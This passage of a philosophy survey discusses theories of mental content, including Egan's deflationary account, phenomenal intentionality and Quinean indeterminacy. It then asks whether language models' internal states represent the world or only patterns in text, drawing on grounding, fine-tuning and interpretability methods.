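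In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein look for both internal representations and dispositions to act. A realist who wants both would need to find a state inside the model that varies with *z* and show that altering that state changes the model's decisions in the way a change of belief should.

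## Deflationary, sceptical and consciousness-based views

Realists about belief assume that there is a fact about what an internal state represents. Causal, teleosemantic and structural theorists also assume this, but they disagree about which physical facts determine what the state represents, and some other philosophers have concluded that no physical facts do.

### Rabbits and rabbit parts

Quine's translator, allowed only behaviour as evidence, could not tell whether "gavagai" applied to rabbits or to undetached rabbit parts. Gates (1996), in *The price of information*, argued that causal and informational theories, which appeal to the causes of a thought to settle what it is about, cannot solve the problem either.

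Suppose some cells in a fox's brain fire for 90 of the 100 rabbits it meets. Every rabbit has undetached parts, such as its ears and liver, and a *rabbit stage*, a momentary slice of the rabbit's life. If the fox meets these things only together, the probability of firing is 0.9 given any of them, so the measures that favoured *cat* over *cat or foggy dog* give all three the same score. Asymmetric dependence seems to fail as well, because it is hard to see how rabbits could stop causing the firing while their stages went on causing it.

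Egan extends the argument to teleosemantics in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, because a detector of fly stages would have fed the frog just as well as a detector of flies. Calvo Garzon (1999) argues in *A Connectionist Defence of the Inscrutability Thesis* that structural theories do no better. Paul Churchland had hoped to base a theory of meaning on comparing the distances among one network's activation patterns with those among another's, but Calvo Garzon argues that more than one translation between the networks would fit the comparison.

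Fodor replied in *The Elm and the Expert* (1994) that a thinker's inferences can exclude the odd interpretations. People hold that nothing is both a rabbit and a rabbit's ear. If RABBIT meant *undetached part of a rabbit* and EAR meant *undetached part of an ear*, the tip of a rabbit's ear would be both, and people should accept that one thing can be both RABBIT and EAR. They don't accept this, so the interpretation is wrong.

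Fodor's reply works if the odd interpretation treats every symbol in the same way. But RABBIT could apply to momentary stages of rabbits while EAR applied to lasting parts of ears. Nothing is both, so this interpretation passes the test. The reply also fits badly with Fodor's other commitments. *Coping with informational atomism* (Jacob, 2020) explains that Fodor wanted basic concepts to get their contents from lawful links with the world, independently of their connections with other concepts.

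In a discussion that Piccinini opened with *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Ryder appealed to causes instead. A rabbit and its liver reflect light differently, so they have different causal powers. Selection favoured systems that track objects because they tracked whole objects rather than undetached parts, just as protons attract electrons and undetached parts of protons do not. Ryder accepts that this assumes some ways of dividing up the world are more natural than others, but he thinks anyone who denies this has also given up the objective things that thoughts were supposed to be about.

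Daniel Weiskopf objected that such assumptions about properties are arguably not naturalistic. Egan similarly holds that a naturalist may not choose between functions by asking which gives a better explanation. Ryder's position seems stronger, because Fodor demanded a condition stated without semantic words, and physics and biology already distinguish whole objects from arbitrary parts of them. The reply is less convincing for rabbit stages, which have nearly all the causal powers the rabbit has at that moment. It also doesn't help with the frog, as Kenneth Aizawa pointed out, since a small dark moving thing is as much a whole object as a fly.

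### How the field divided

The discussion took place in about late 2010 and drew 108 comments. Piccinini began it after talking to three philosophers with links to Rutgers University, where Fodor taught. He had understood them to say that people there generally considered psychosemantics a failure, but he thought it had made important progress.

Egan, one of the three, did not remember claiming there was a consensus. Her point was that no existing theory picks out contents as fine-grained as those we assume thoughts have, and that minor changes would not help. Aizawa knew of no major advance since 1993. Eric Thomson, who studies the brains of rats, replied that information is necessary for content even if it isn't sufficient, and that philosophers were asking for the answer before the science was ready. Josh Weisberg suggested that precise content might arise only with language, in which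 case a theory of content for frogs would not have to assign precise content to their internal states.

Chalmers reported that pessimism about causal and teleological theories was the received wisdom in many parts of the profession, but added that such wisdom is often wrong. He expected a successful theory to give more weight to inference, and perhaps to experience.

Past failures count against a project only to the extent that people have tried the available options. By 2010 philosophers had done little to combine the main approaches, and Shea's theory, which uses both function and structure, did not appear until 2018. However, the pessimists were right that no theory had produced fine-grained contents that most philosophers could accept, and none has since.

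### Egan's account

Egan responds by giving up the search for a relation that fixes content. She thinks the vehicles are real, but that we assign contents to them for our own purposes. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, a summary of her 2025 book, she adds that a state of the same kind could have had a different content or none.

One of her examples is the detection of edges in David Marr's 1982 theory of vision. Suppose that six neighbouring points in an image have brightness 10, 10, 10, 50, 50 and 50. The visual system first smooths the values to remove noise, a step we can ignore here. For each inner point, it then computes

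left neighbour − 2 × the point itself + right neighbour.

The results are 0, 40, −40 and 0. The switch from positive to negative marks the place where brightness changes most steeply.

Egan's *theory proper* includes this mathematical function, the steps and structures that compute it, and some facts about the animal's surroundings, such as that brightness usually changes steeply at the edges of objects. She thinks this is enough to explain how the animal finds its way around a table. We can add that the switch *represents an edge*, but this is an *intentional gloss*, an informal description that connects the theory with how the animal sees where things are, which is what we wanted to explain. The gloss also lets us call it a mistake when a shadow produces the same pattern. If the same circuit received sound levels from a row of microphones, it would compute the same function, but nobody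 would say that it represented the edge of a table.

The choice of gloss depends on the question. Egan would say that the frog's state represents a fly if the question is how the frog fits into its environment, and a small dark moving thing if the question is how its visual system works. She answers Quine that scientists write in a public language, which favours flies and rabbits over their temporal stages. She also distinguishes her view from interpretationism as philosophers normally understand it, because the vehicles have their causal roles whether or not anyone interprets them.

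#### Can the theory do without content?

A reader of Egan's summary objected that a scientist who looks for a "prey-catching mechanism" has already interpreted the animal, so theory and gloss cannot be separated. Egan answered that scientists do use content to describe what they want to explain, but that the explanation itself need not mention it. This seems right. A chemist, for example, can start by asking why a wine tastes sour and end with an explanation that mentions only acids.

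A harder question is whether the facts about the surroundings that Egan appeals to already amount to content. Shea would say that the state represents an edge *because* its correlation with edges explains the animal's success. Egan accepts the correlation and its part in the explanation, but denies that any one correlation is the content regardless of what we want to know. *Decoding cognitive neuroscience* defends the opposing view that content plays an explanatory role in some neuroscientific studies, and offers principles for identifying those studies.

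*Troubles with mathematical contents* argues that mathematical contents fail accepted tests for a theory of content, including determinacy. The electronic gate that computes either "and" or "or", depending on how we read its voltages, illustrates the lack of determinacy. Egan can reply that there is little point in asking whether a state *really* represents a certain number. In her view, the mathematical description is justified if it captures how the mechanism's causes and effects are organised.

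Neander (2015), in *Why I'm not a Content Pragmatist*, doubts that content pragmatism is a stable position. She thinks it threatens to turn into dualism, eliminativism (the view that there are no contents) or the naturalism it was meant to replace. The worry is serious because the view relies on scientists' purposes, and a purpose is itself a mental state with content. If these purposes have content independently of any gloss, we need a theory of that content. If they don't, it is hard to see how they could make one gloss correct and another incorrect. Egan's account therefore works better for edge detectors than for scientists' own mental states.

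### Representations or relays?

In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), William Ramsey argues that a state deserves to be called a representation only if it works sufficiently like familiar examples, such as maps and sentences, and its content is relevant to its role. Otherwise it may be a *mere causal relay*, which passes on an effect as a row of dominoes does.

The standard test case is the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. As the engine speeds up, a spinning shaft swings two weighted arms outwards. The rising arms partly close a valve, which reduces the flow of steam and slows the engine. The angle of the arms correlates with the engine's speed, and the governor uses it to control that speed. William Bechtel counts the angle as a representation, but Ramsey does not. Ramsey also regards the internal states in many models of neural networks as relays. But he accepts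 that Cummins's toy car represents its track, because the slit that steers it has the same structure as the track. François Tonneau objected that, by this standard, a key represents a lock.

Egan replies that every successful explanation of representation will eventually reach states that look like mere relays. Biochemistry explains life in terms of molecules that are not alive, and nobody concludes from this that life does not exist. Similarly, a rat's place cells act on one another only through their electrical and chemical properties, even if the rat uses them as a map.

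The reply shows that being a relay does not prevent a state from being a representation. Ramsey's demand is still reasonable, because we need a reason to call one relay a representation and another merely a link in a causal chain. For Egan, the reason is that a theory of a cognitive capacity assigns the state a content. A realist like Shea would look for a system that reaches the same result by many routes because of how its states relate to the world. By that standard, the governor is a borderline case, since it corrects for many disturbances but in only one way.

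### Does information ever become content?

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, in *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013), reject content for basic forms of cognition such as simple perception and movement. They call their main argument the *hard problem of content*. The rings in a tree stump covary with the tree's age, but they don't represent the tree as being that age, and they cannot be wrong about it. Giving a state the biological function of responding to such information does not help, they argue, because a state can respond to something without representing it as being a certain way. They instead explain basic cognition by the continuing interaction between an animal and its surroundings.

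Hutto and Myin argue that covariance and function can never produce content, but they do not deny that people have thoughts with truth conditions. In *Radicalizing Enactivism?*, Piccinini objects that if they are right, it is unclear how human thought acquired content by natural means. He concludes that the argument "proves too much" and that we should reject one of its premises. Hutto and Myin can answer that language and shared social practices give human thought its content, but then they must explain how those practices produce truth conditions without relying on thoughts that already have them.

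Teleosemanticists can also question the step from function to content. A state with a function already has a condition of success. Hutto and Myin are right that this is much less than a claim that something is the case. Whether it is enough for content depends on how broadly we use the word "content".

### Content from conscious experience

Aizawa recalled that Chalmers asked philosophers at a 1993 summer institute at Rutgers which approach to original content was most promising. The most popular answer was John Searle's. Chalmers remembered that those who chose it were in effect voting to give consciousness a central role. The resulting research programme, *phenomenal intentionality*, holds that the most basic kind of content comes from what experience is like for the person who has it.

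Searle argued that thoughts present things under particular aspects. Someone can want water without wanting H₂O, although water is H₂O. He held that nothing outside consciousness fixes the aspect, so an unconscious state has content only if it could become conscious. Terence Horgan and John Tienson claimed in 2002 that two people with exactly the same experiences share a kind of content, even if one of them is a brain in a vat. Uriah Kriegel holds that only experiences have content of their own, and that an unconscious state has whatever content an ideal interpreter would assign to it.

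This approach is attractive partly because experience seems to have definite content. Adam Pautz, another participant in the 2010 discussion, accepted that it might be indeterminate whether a thought is about rabbits. But he found it implausible that his experience of a tomato might represent, instead of roundness, some strange property that merely coincides with roundness in everything he is likely to meet.

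It is harder to explain how experience could distinguish rabbits from undetached rabbit parts. Thomson asked whether anyone would notice if a perception of a rabbit were replaced by a perception of undetached rabbit parts. If not, experience cannot determine which of the two is perceived. Horgan and Tienson reply that *thinking* has its own feel, which differs between thoughts about rabbits and thoughts about collections of rabbit parts. Many philosophers find no such feel when they introspect, or attribute any difference to the words running through their minds.

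#### The mismatch argument

Angela Mendelovici directs her main argument at all *tracking theories*, which tie a state's content to what it detects, correlates with or has the function of indicating. Applied to colour, it goes as follows:

1. The experience of a tomato's colour tracks something like its *reflectance*, the proportion of light that its surface reflects at each wavelength.
2. If a tracking theory is true, the experience therefore represents that reflectance.
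3. But the experience represents a simple, uniform quality. This is how the colour seems, and it is also what guides people's judgements, such as that red is more like orange than like green.
4. Therefore the tracking theory is false.

Mendelovici thinks that colour experience represents tomatoes as having a simple quality they lack, so it misrepresents them even when everything is working normally. Tracking theories have trouble allowing for this, because they explain error as a departure from the cases that fix the content.

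A tracking theorist can deny the third premise. People thought about water before they knew it was H₂O, and an experience could likewise represent a reflectance without revealing what a reflectance is. Mendelovici can answer that the colour's simple appearance still needs explaining, and that tracking doesn't explain it. In the 2010 discussion, Ryder doubted that introspection reveals the contents of perception at all. He could be persuaded, for example, that the experience of lifting an object represents how easy the object is to wield and not its weight. His doubt weakens the appeal to how colours seem, but not the appeal to the judgements people make. The argument is stronger for colour than for shape, where what people seem to see is much closer to what their eyes track.

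#### Systems without experience

If all original content comes from experience, a system without experience has no original content, however well it predicts, reasons or acts. An unconscious language model could have only derived content, for instance because people interpret its output, or because an ideal interpreter would assign contents to its states, as in Kriegel's theory. A conscious model might have original content. To find out whether a model is conscious, we would need to know which physical systems have experiences, and there is no agreed way to tell.

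If original content requires consciousness, as phenomenal intentionality theorists hold, then edge detection in early vision has none, because it is unconscious. These theorists could therefore accept Egan's account of much of vision science. Swampman, by contrast, would think from his first moment if he were conscious. Critics complain that the approach explains content by consciousness, which is at least as mysterious. One participant in the 2010 discussion summed up Searle's positive theory as "the brain does it".

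### Are a network's features real?

A recent sceptical argument concerns the vehicles themselves. In May 2026, Pope Leo XIV called in an encyclical for more research into *interpretability*, the study of how AI systems work internally. In *Reify This*, Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht (2026) replied that the field often resembles discredited work on intelligence testing. They accuse it of *reification*, treating an abstraction as if it were a concrete thing.

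Weatherby and colleagues draw a comparison with psychologists such as Charles Spearman, who used the statistical method of factor analysis to summarise scores on many tests with a single number. Spearman believed this number measured something real, general intelligence. Following Stephen Jay Gould, Weatherby and colleagues point out that one can extract such a summary from any set of measurements, even of oak trees, boat speeds and cats' whiskers.

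A single summary can account for much of the variation in a set of test scores even if no single ability underlies them. Suppose there are ten tests and every pair has a correlation of 0.3. The first principal component, which is the best single summary of the scores, then accounts for (1 + 9 × 0.3)/10, or 37%, of the variation. One underlying ability could produce these correlations, but so could many separate abilities that each affect several tests. The worry is that a feature extracted from a network's activations may likewise be a product of the method.

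Egan's position is quite different, because she doubts only that the *contents* we assign exist independently of our purposes. Mace and Roskies come closer to the reification charge in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism* by questioning whether she can be a realist about vehicles, given how much happens in a brain. Egan answers in *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies* that scientists want theories that still hold where a particular gloss would not apply. A vehicle should therefore keep its causal role when we change our description of it.

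That answer suggests how to test the charge that a feature is an artefact. If it is, the same method should find equally convincing features in a network with random weights, and different methods should not tend to agree on it. The charge would be less plausible if the feature appeared only after training, turned up again with other methods and fresh data, and changed the network's behaviour as predicted when researchers altered it. Researchers can run this last test because they can change a network's activations directly, whereas Spearman could not raise a person's general intelligence while leaving everything else alone.

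Weatherby and colleagues stress that researchers at different laboratories disagree about what internal representations are and how to find them. This is a good reason for caution about any single method, but it doesn't show that representations are unreal. Biologists also disagreed about what genes were long before they knew that genes were real. Whether a representation is real has to be settled feature by feature. Even a feature that passed every test might have the wrong label, since a real state that researchers call "cat" could actually be responding to fur.

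## Whether a network trained on text represents words or the world

A language model trained only on text has been exposed to the word "cat" in an enormous number of sentences, but never to a cat or even a picture of one. Suppose a certain pattern appears in its activations whenever a passage is about cats. The pattern could represent cats, the word "cat", or the way that word tends to occur near words such as "purr" and "vet".

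In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called this the *symbol grounding problem* for programs that manipulate symbols. He imagined trying to learn Chinese from nothing but a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every entry leads only to more Chinese words, so the learner seems unable to find out what any of them refers to. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the idea to language models. They imagined two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, who exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, then breaks the connection and answers one of the islanders itself. It may reply sensibly to a message about coconuts, but it has no way of connecting the signal with coconuts. Bender and Koller expected a question about building a coconut catapult to expose the octopus. Language models now usually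 answer such questions plausibly, so the harder case is an octopus whose replies never expose it.

Whether a model's printed sentences have meaning is a separate question. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) reports that Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that they can, because a model's inputs are not bare strings. They draw on a tradition that, in Baggio and Murphy's summary, explains reference by unbroken chains of usage. A model's use of "Napoleon" might then inherit its reference from earlier speakers, as a living person's use of the name does. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, also judges the outputs by theories of linguistic meaning instead of theories of mental content. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reply that literal meaning requires intentions of a kind that models cannot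 plausibly have. The meaning of the output does not settle what the internal states are about, because a photocopier can also produce meaningful sentences about Napoleon without anything inside it representing him.

In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported that they could read the locations of places from a language model's activations with a linear formula, which multiplies each activation by a fixed number and adds up the results. In some model, for example, the sum might be about 60 when the text mentions Oslo, 42 for Rome and 30 for Cairo, which are roughly the cities' latitudes. *From Tokens to States* (2026) counts the finding as evidence that language models contain world models. Marcus, in *muddles about models*, accepted the result but objected that a correlation with space is not a representation of it. The sum may also correlate with how often people mention snow when they write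 about a city, or with where people believe the city is.

### A link to the world and a function

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023, final version 2026), Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some states of language models are about the world. They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding. Four of them connect one representation with another, such as a word with a sensory image, other words, another speaker's understanding of it, or a database entry. Only the fifth, *referential grounding*, connects a representation with a thing in the world, so only it could help the learner with the dictionary.

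Following the mainstream of teleosemantics, they set two conditions for it:

1. The state carries information about the thing, through some causal connection with it.
2. Selection or learning has given the state the function of carrying that information.

A system can meet these conditions without having a mind, understanding language or being conscious. Cells that detect edges in the visual cortex meet them without understanding what an edge is.

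Coelho Mollo and Millière think the first condition is easy to satisfy. People who write about Rome have visited it, looked at maps or read other people who did, so its position has influenced what they write. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) similarly attributes patterns of co-occurrence in text to patterns in human experience of the world. The model's connection with Rome is indirect, but most people can think about enriched uranium even though their connection with it is also indirect.

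Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that people often write about things that are absent, past or fictional, so an occurrence of the word "coconut" is poor evidence that a coconut is nearby. This is a serious problem for a state that is supposed to signal that a coconut is present. It matters less for a state that represents latitude, because the evidence about Rome's position lies in the overall pattern of what people write, and no single sentence has to indicate that Rome is near.

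Cojocariu, in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?* (a 2026 text in a journal issue dated 2023), accepts that there is a causal chain but distinguishes causal *ancestry* from causal *coupling*. A fly controls the firing of a frog's detector from moment to moment, and the firing stops when the fly leaves. Fires are only among the distant causes of a model's weights. Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars. The settlers soon use "outside" differently, because going outside can kill them, but the model keeps recommending a step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on new text.

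The Mars example shows that a model's information can go out of date, as a person's can. A traveller who relies on an old guidebook may be wrong about a restaurant that has since closed, but the mistake is possible only because the traveller's belief is about that restaurant. People can also think about Napoleon without being coupled to him. Coupling is a plausible requirement for perception, but requiring it for all representation would rule out most human thought.

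### Is gradient descent a kind of selection?

The second condition is harder to meet. *Gradient descent*, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights in training, gives a state a function only if it retains the state because of something the state does.

A very small model shows what happens. Let *d* be the difference between the latitude state's values for two cities, in tens of degrees, so that for Oslo and Rome *d* is 1.8. The training text reads "Oslo lies north of Rome", and the model has to choose between "north" and "south". It gives "north" the probability

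*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*wd*)),

where the weight *w* is the strength of the link between the state and the output. With the usual penalty of −log *p*, one step of gradient descent gives

new *w* = *w* + η(1 − *p*)*d*,

where η sets the size of the step. Suppose that *w* starts at 0 and η is 0.5. The model first gives "north" a probability of 0.5. The step raises *w* to 0.45, and the probability rises to 0.69. In a full network, the same procedure also adjusts the weights that produce the state's value for each city.

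The link grows because using the state in this way makes the right word more probable. The link's effects therefore explain why it exists, which is the central idea of a selected function. Natural selection keeps the successful variants among many, whereas gradient descent calculates which small change would improve a single network. The organisers of a November 2026 workshop at the Center for Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence in Copenhagen still listed among their questions whether AI models undergo selection "in the proper sense". But teleosemantics already allows functions to come from an individual's learning, without a population of competitors. Landau and Keren also hold that the relevant functions need not come from biological evolution alone, and Cojocariu grants that training involves genuine selection.

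Even so, training does not give every state a function. A pattern that matches latitude might accompany another pattern that the model uses, as the heart's thumping accompanies its pumping. If nothing later in the network depends on the pattern, its match with latitude cannot be why training kept it.

The formula also shows which effects matter, since it contains the word that came next in the text but not the position of either city. If the text had said "south", the same step would have changed *w* to −0.45, wherever Oslo and Rome really were. Cojocariu makes this point by asking what training selects *against*. Frogs that failed to detect flies went hungry, so they were tested by the same world that their states represented, whereas a language model in training is tested only on its words.

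### Predicting text by way of the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that predicting the next word is only the model's *proximate* function. Its states may also have *ultimate* functions, which they perform through prediction and which can concern the world. Their main reason is that the same state of the world can be described in a vast number of ways. A model could memorise each description, but keeping track of the underlying facts requires storing far less. For example, 1,000 cities form 499,500 pairs, but a model needs only the 1,000 latitudes to work out which city in any pair is further north. Training therefore tends to favour states that track such facts.

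They make this claim only tentatively, and only for some kinds of text. Their best example is Othello-GPT, a small network trained on lists of Othello moves, which developed states that track the positions of the pieces. Othello has fixed rules and a limited set of pieces and squares, whereas ordinary text is much less orderly.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), reaches the opposite conclusion from the same theory. It argues that current language models have serious trouble meeting the requirement of a selection history, and that the activations of a model with no fine-tuning represent *co-occurrence statistics*, facts about which words appear together. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, reaches a related view by treating a language model as a scientific model. He argues that it represents a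 class of appropriate text that its makers have constructed, and does not directly represent the world.

A comparison with the frog supports this conclusion. The frog's state responds to a pattern of light on the retina, but the frog feeds on the fly, which is a reason to think the state represents the fly rather than the light. In pre-training, the initial training on predicting text, the network instead lowers its penalty by matching the text, whether or not the text is true. Tracking latitude helps only as a means to that end. Papineau's version of teleosemantics, on which a state represents the condition under which the behaviour it prompts will succeed, seems to give the same result, because the network's behaviour is to favour a certain word, and this succeeds if that word comes next.

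This argument establishes what the whole model is for, but a part of the model could still have a different function. In an example from Williams, a model continues a text by someone who knows little geography. It might first identify the real capital and then depart from that answer to predict the writer's mistake. A state could then represent a fact about the world even though the model's overall task is to predict words. The economy argument makes such states likely wherever facts about the world are the simplest explanation of the text. It doesn't show that a particular state represents such a fact, since a summary of how people write about cities might have worked just as well.

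### Accuracy, or what the raters believe

Coelho Mollo and Millière are more confident about models fine-tuned on people's preferences. They imagine judges who always prefer the more truthful of two answers. Whether an answer succeeds then depends on the world, and training keeps the internal states that help produce true answers. On this account, a model that sometimes invents facts can still have states about the world, because inventing facts is a failure at something those states are for.

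Grindrod thinks it would be odd if fine-tuning made the difference between having content and lacking it, because it is a relatively marginal procedure and not what makes language models so impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that content has little to do with impressive performance. Very simple organisms have states with content, and a complex system might produce impressive text without any. This is a good answer, but fine-tuning can give the latitude state a new function only if the training material includes questions that the state helps to answer. A model fine-tuned on cookery and law might therefore have states about the world in those subjects but not in geography.

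The ICML paper concludes that fine-tuning redirects a model's states towards human *beliefs*, as people express them in text and ratings. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) likewise argues that truths about the world reach a model only through the people behind its data and feedback, who can easily distort them. Suppose 70 of 100 raters think New York is further north than Rome, although Rome is about one degree further north. Most raters will prefer the false answer, and training will favour a state that puts the cities in the wrong order. That state is mistaken if it represents latitude, but correct if it represents what people believe about latitude.

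Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that the raters' beliefs only carry facts to the model, as light carries information about a fly to a frog. However, the model earns the same reward for matching a false belief as for matching a true one, whereas a frog gets no food from a fly-like pattern of light without a fly. This favours the ICML paper's reading wherever raters rely on their own opinions. If developers make the raters check an atlas, training will favour a state that follows the map over one that follows popular belief. What a fine-tuned model's states represent may therefore depend on how carefully developers collected the ratings.

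The ICML paper adds that, at least when it comes to understanding, a system can be competent about the world without representing it. A model that represented only people's beliefs about latitude would answer most questions about latitude correctly. The difference between representing latitude and representing beliefs about it would matter for questions people get wrong.

Cojocariu objects to fine-tuning for a different reason. The frog that detects the fly is also the one that eats or goes hungry. With a language model, the raters are in contact with the world, and the model receives only a number that scores its text. He concludes that the model's connection with the world derives from theirs.

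Borrowing a standard of success does not seem to be a problem in itself. A sniffer dog looks for explosives because its handler rewards it for finding them. The dog gets no direct benefit from explosives, and the handler decides what counts as a find, but the dog's internal state still seems to be about explosives. A defender of Cojocariu will reply that the dog can smell them. The objection therefore depends more on the network's lack of contact with the world than on who sets the standard. Cojocariu requires contact because he thinks organisms achieve grounding through experience, before they have any language or representations. That puts him closer to Hutto and Myin, who deny that basic minds have content, than to any teleosemanticist. A reader who does not share this starting point has less reason to accept his conclusion.

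Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that, on their view, two models with identical weights could differ in what their states refer to. Suppose that one model is pre-trained and then fine-tuned, while another is only pre-trained but ends up with the same weights by coincidence. The two models would give the same answers to every question, yet any state that owed its reference to fine-tuning in the first model would lack that reference in the second. This case resembles Swampman but is less extreme, since the second model does have a history. If their view is right, nobody could determine what a state represents by examining the network alone, and researchers would also need the records of its training.

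### When a model uses a correspondence

A structural theory might seem to avoid these questions about history. Anders Søgaard, for example, has replied to the octopus argument by appealing to structural correspondence. Williams describes a 2021 study by Mostafa Abdou and colleagues, who compared the activations that colour words produce in language models with a standard map of how colours look. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations, and the match between the two structures was modest but statistically significant.

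Williams warns that the match could be a by-product of how people use colour words. People use "navy" and "turquoise" in ways that partly reflect how the colours look, so a model that captured only the patterns of use would also match the colours. Like Shea, Williams requires that the system *exploit* the correspondence, and he divides this requirement into two questions.

The first question is whether later processing responds to the *relation* between the internal states. Williams cites an experiment by Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick on questions about capital cities. When a model answered that the capital of Poland is Warsaw, one of its layers added a vector to the activations, and without that step the model would have said "Poland". When the researchers added the same vector while the model was processing other countries, it tended to change "China" to "Beijing" and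 "Somalia" to "Mogadishu", or at least to move the capital up the model's ranking of possible answers, though it had no effect in 37% of cases. The result suggests that some models use a relation between vectors that corresponds to the relation between a country and its capital.

The second question is whether the match with the world helps explain the model's success, which depends on what the model's task is. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków but hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name the capital, but succeeds if its task is to predict what people write. So it is unclear whether a model that only takes in and produces text has any tasks that concern the world. Williams, like Shea, decides by looking at the training history. Pre-training rewards probable text, whereas raters can reject an answer *because*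 it is false, so he concludes that models fine-tuned on feedback can have the task of giving true answers.

Structure does not replace history, but Williams adds a way to test rival interpretations. Researchers could adjust a model's activations to match either the real world or the statistics of text more closely, and see which change improves its performance more. The test requires cases where the world and the statistics differ. For instance, "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with the capital, "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with the capital, "Abuja".

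Chen and colleagues carried out part of such a test in 2023. They found directions in two models' activations that matched latitude and longitude, then pushed the activations for a city towards or away from the values for its true position. Pushing them away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, and pushing them towards the true values helped slightly. This is good evidence that the models used the states, but it does not show that the states represented location, because the researchers did not compare the effect with that of any pattern in the text. Williams also points out that neither model had been fine-tuned on human feedback, so on his account their success should be measured by how probable their answers were as text, not by whether they were true.

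The accounts assign the following contents to the latitude state, assuming that the model uses it.

| Account | After pre-training only | After fine-tuning for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Latitude, if tracking it was an efficient way to predict text | Latitude, if the fine-tuning covered geography |
| *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* | How city names co-occur with other words | What people believe about where cities are |
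| Cojocariu | Nothing in the world; the state only mirrors patterns in text | Still nothing in the world; the raters supply the connection |
| Williams | Latitude or word patterns, whichever match better explains probable text | Latitude or word patterns, whichever match better explains true answers |

Misplaced cities would not show whether the state represents the world or what people write about it. If the state placed New York north of Rome, it might be misrepresenting latitude or correctly representing how people write about the two cities. Williams's test is more informative because it examines what the match does for the model. But it can't fully answer the question, because we need to know what counts as success before we can run it.

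### Why a camera is not enough

Harnad proposed solving the grounding problem by connecting symbols with sensory representations, such as those a model might form of cats if it had a camera. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that this only connects one representation with another, and does not explain what makes the sensory representation about anything. Whatever fixes the content of a visual state could in principle also fix the content of a state that came from text.

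Coelho Mollo and Millière's example is CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions. Training brings the vectors for a picture and its caption closer together and moves mismatched pairs apart. The pictures come from the world, so CLIP meets the first condition. But success in training depends only on matching captions to pictures, and they doubt that this gives CLIP's states the function of tracking anything beyond the matching task. They make the same point about SayCan, a robot in which a language model breaks a spoken request into steps and a separate system carries them out. The success or failure of the robot's movements never changes the language model, so having a body adds nothing to what the model's states represent.

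On this view, cameras and bodies are therefore not sufficient for reference, and they are not necessary either if fine-tuning on text can supply the right function. The argument that they are not sufficient is stronger, because it relies only on the widely shared premise that a source of information is not enough without a use for it, while the argument that they are not necessary depends on the disputed claim about raters. CLIP is also a harder case than Coelho Mollo and Millière allow. If the economy argument works for text, it may work for CLIP too, since the simplest way to match thousands of cat pictures with their captions may be to keep track of which pictures show cats.

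### Training on real outcomes

Developers now often train models on the results of their actions as well as on people's ratings of their answers. Suppose a model sets the tilt of solar panels in many cities and is rewarded for the electricity a meter records. At noon on an equinox, a panel faces the sun directly when its tilt equals the city's latitude. The power is proportional to the cosine of the error, so an error of 30 degrees reduces it by about 13%. If most people were wrong about where Rome is, a latitude state that matched their beliefs would lead to less reward than one that matched the facts. The reward no longer depends on raters' opinions, so the main reason for saying that the state represents what people believe no longer applies.

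Using a tool does not by itself bring about this change. A model that looks up Poland's capital online will give the new answer after the government moves, so it has a more direct source of information than its training text. But if its search results have never affected its training, the case resembles SayCan. The tool improves the information without giving the model's states a new function, unless a model can acquire temporary functions while it works on a task, as Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest.

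Training on outcomes is an active area of research, and ICML 2026 included a workshop on reinforcement learning from "world feedback". In a 2026 post on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to robot models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which learn from images, language and the robot's own movements together. Training keeps some of these models' internal states because they help the robot bring about a result, much as learning does in an animal.

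A reader of the post objected that engineers also tune simple industrial controllers to guide successful behaviour, and that people decide what counts as success in both cases. The sniffer dog example suggests that a state can have content even when humans control the reward. Coelho Mollo and Millière can also accept that some very simple devices, such as these controllers, have states with content, because they do not take content to be a sign of a mind.

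In new systems, it is also less clear what does the representing. An AI agent may combine a language model with a memory, a planning program and tools, and these parts may have different histories. If the agent keeps the latitudes of cities in a file it wrote itself, the file might represent them even if no state of the language model does. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a theory of content for such systems may have to treat each component separately.

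They also raise the possibility that a model's states have contents that match no human concept. For example, training might favour a state that combines a city's latitude and elevation, because together they predict the weather that people write about. Such a state would be about the world, but "latitude" would be the wrong name for what it represents.

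## Reading content from neural activity

Researchers use much the same three methods to find out what a state represents in a brain and in an artificial network. They train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some fact from the system's activity. They intervene on the activity and see what changes. They also train a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that splits the activity into many patterns, and then try to label each pattern.

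A successful probe shows that neural activity carries information, so it bears most directly on causal and informational theories. An intervention can show that the rest of the system uses a state, which teleosemantic, structural and functional role theories all require in some form. A sparse autoencoder only suggests which patterns might be vehicles, so researchers then have to use probes and interventions to test whether those patterns carry information and whether the system uses them.

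### Decoding brain scans

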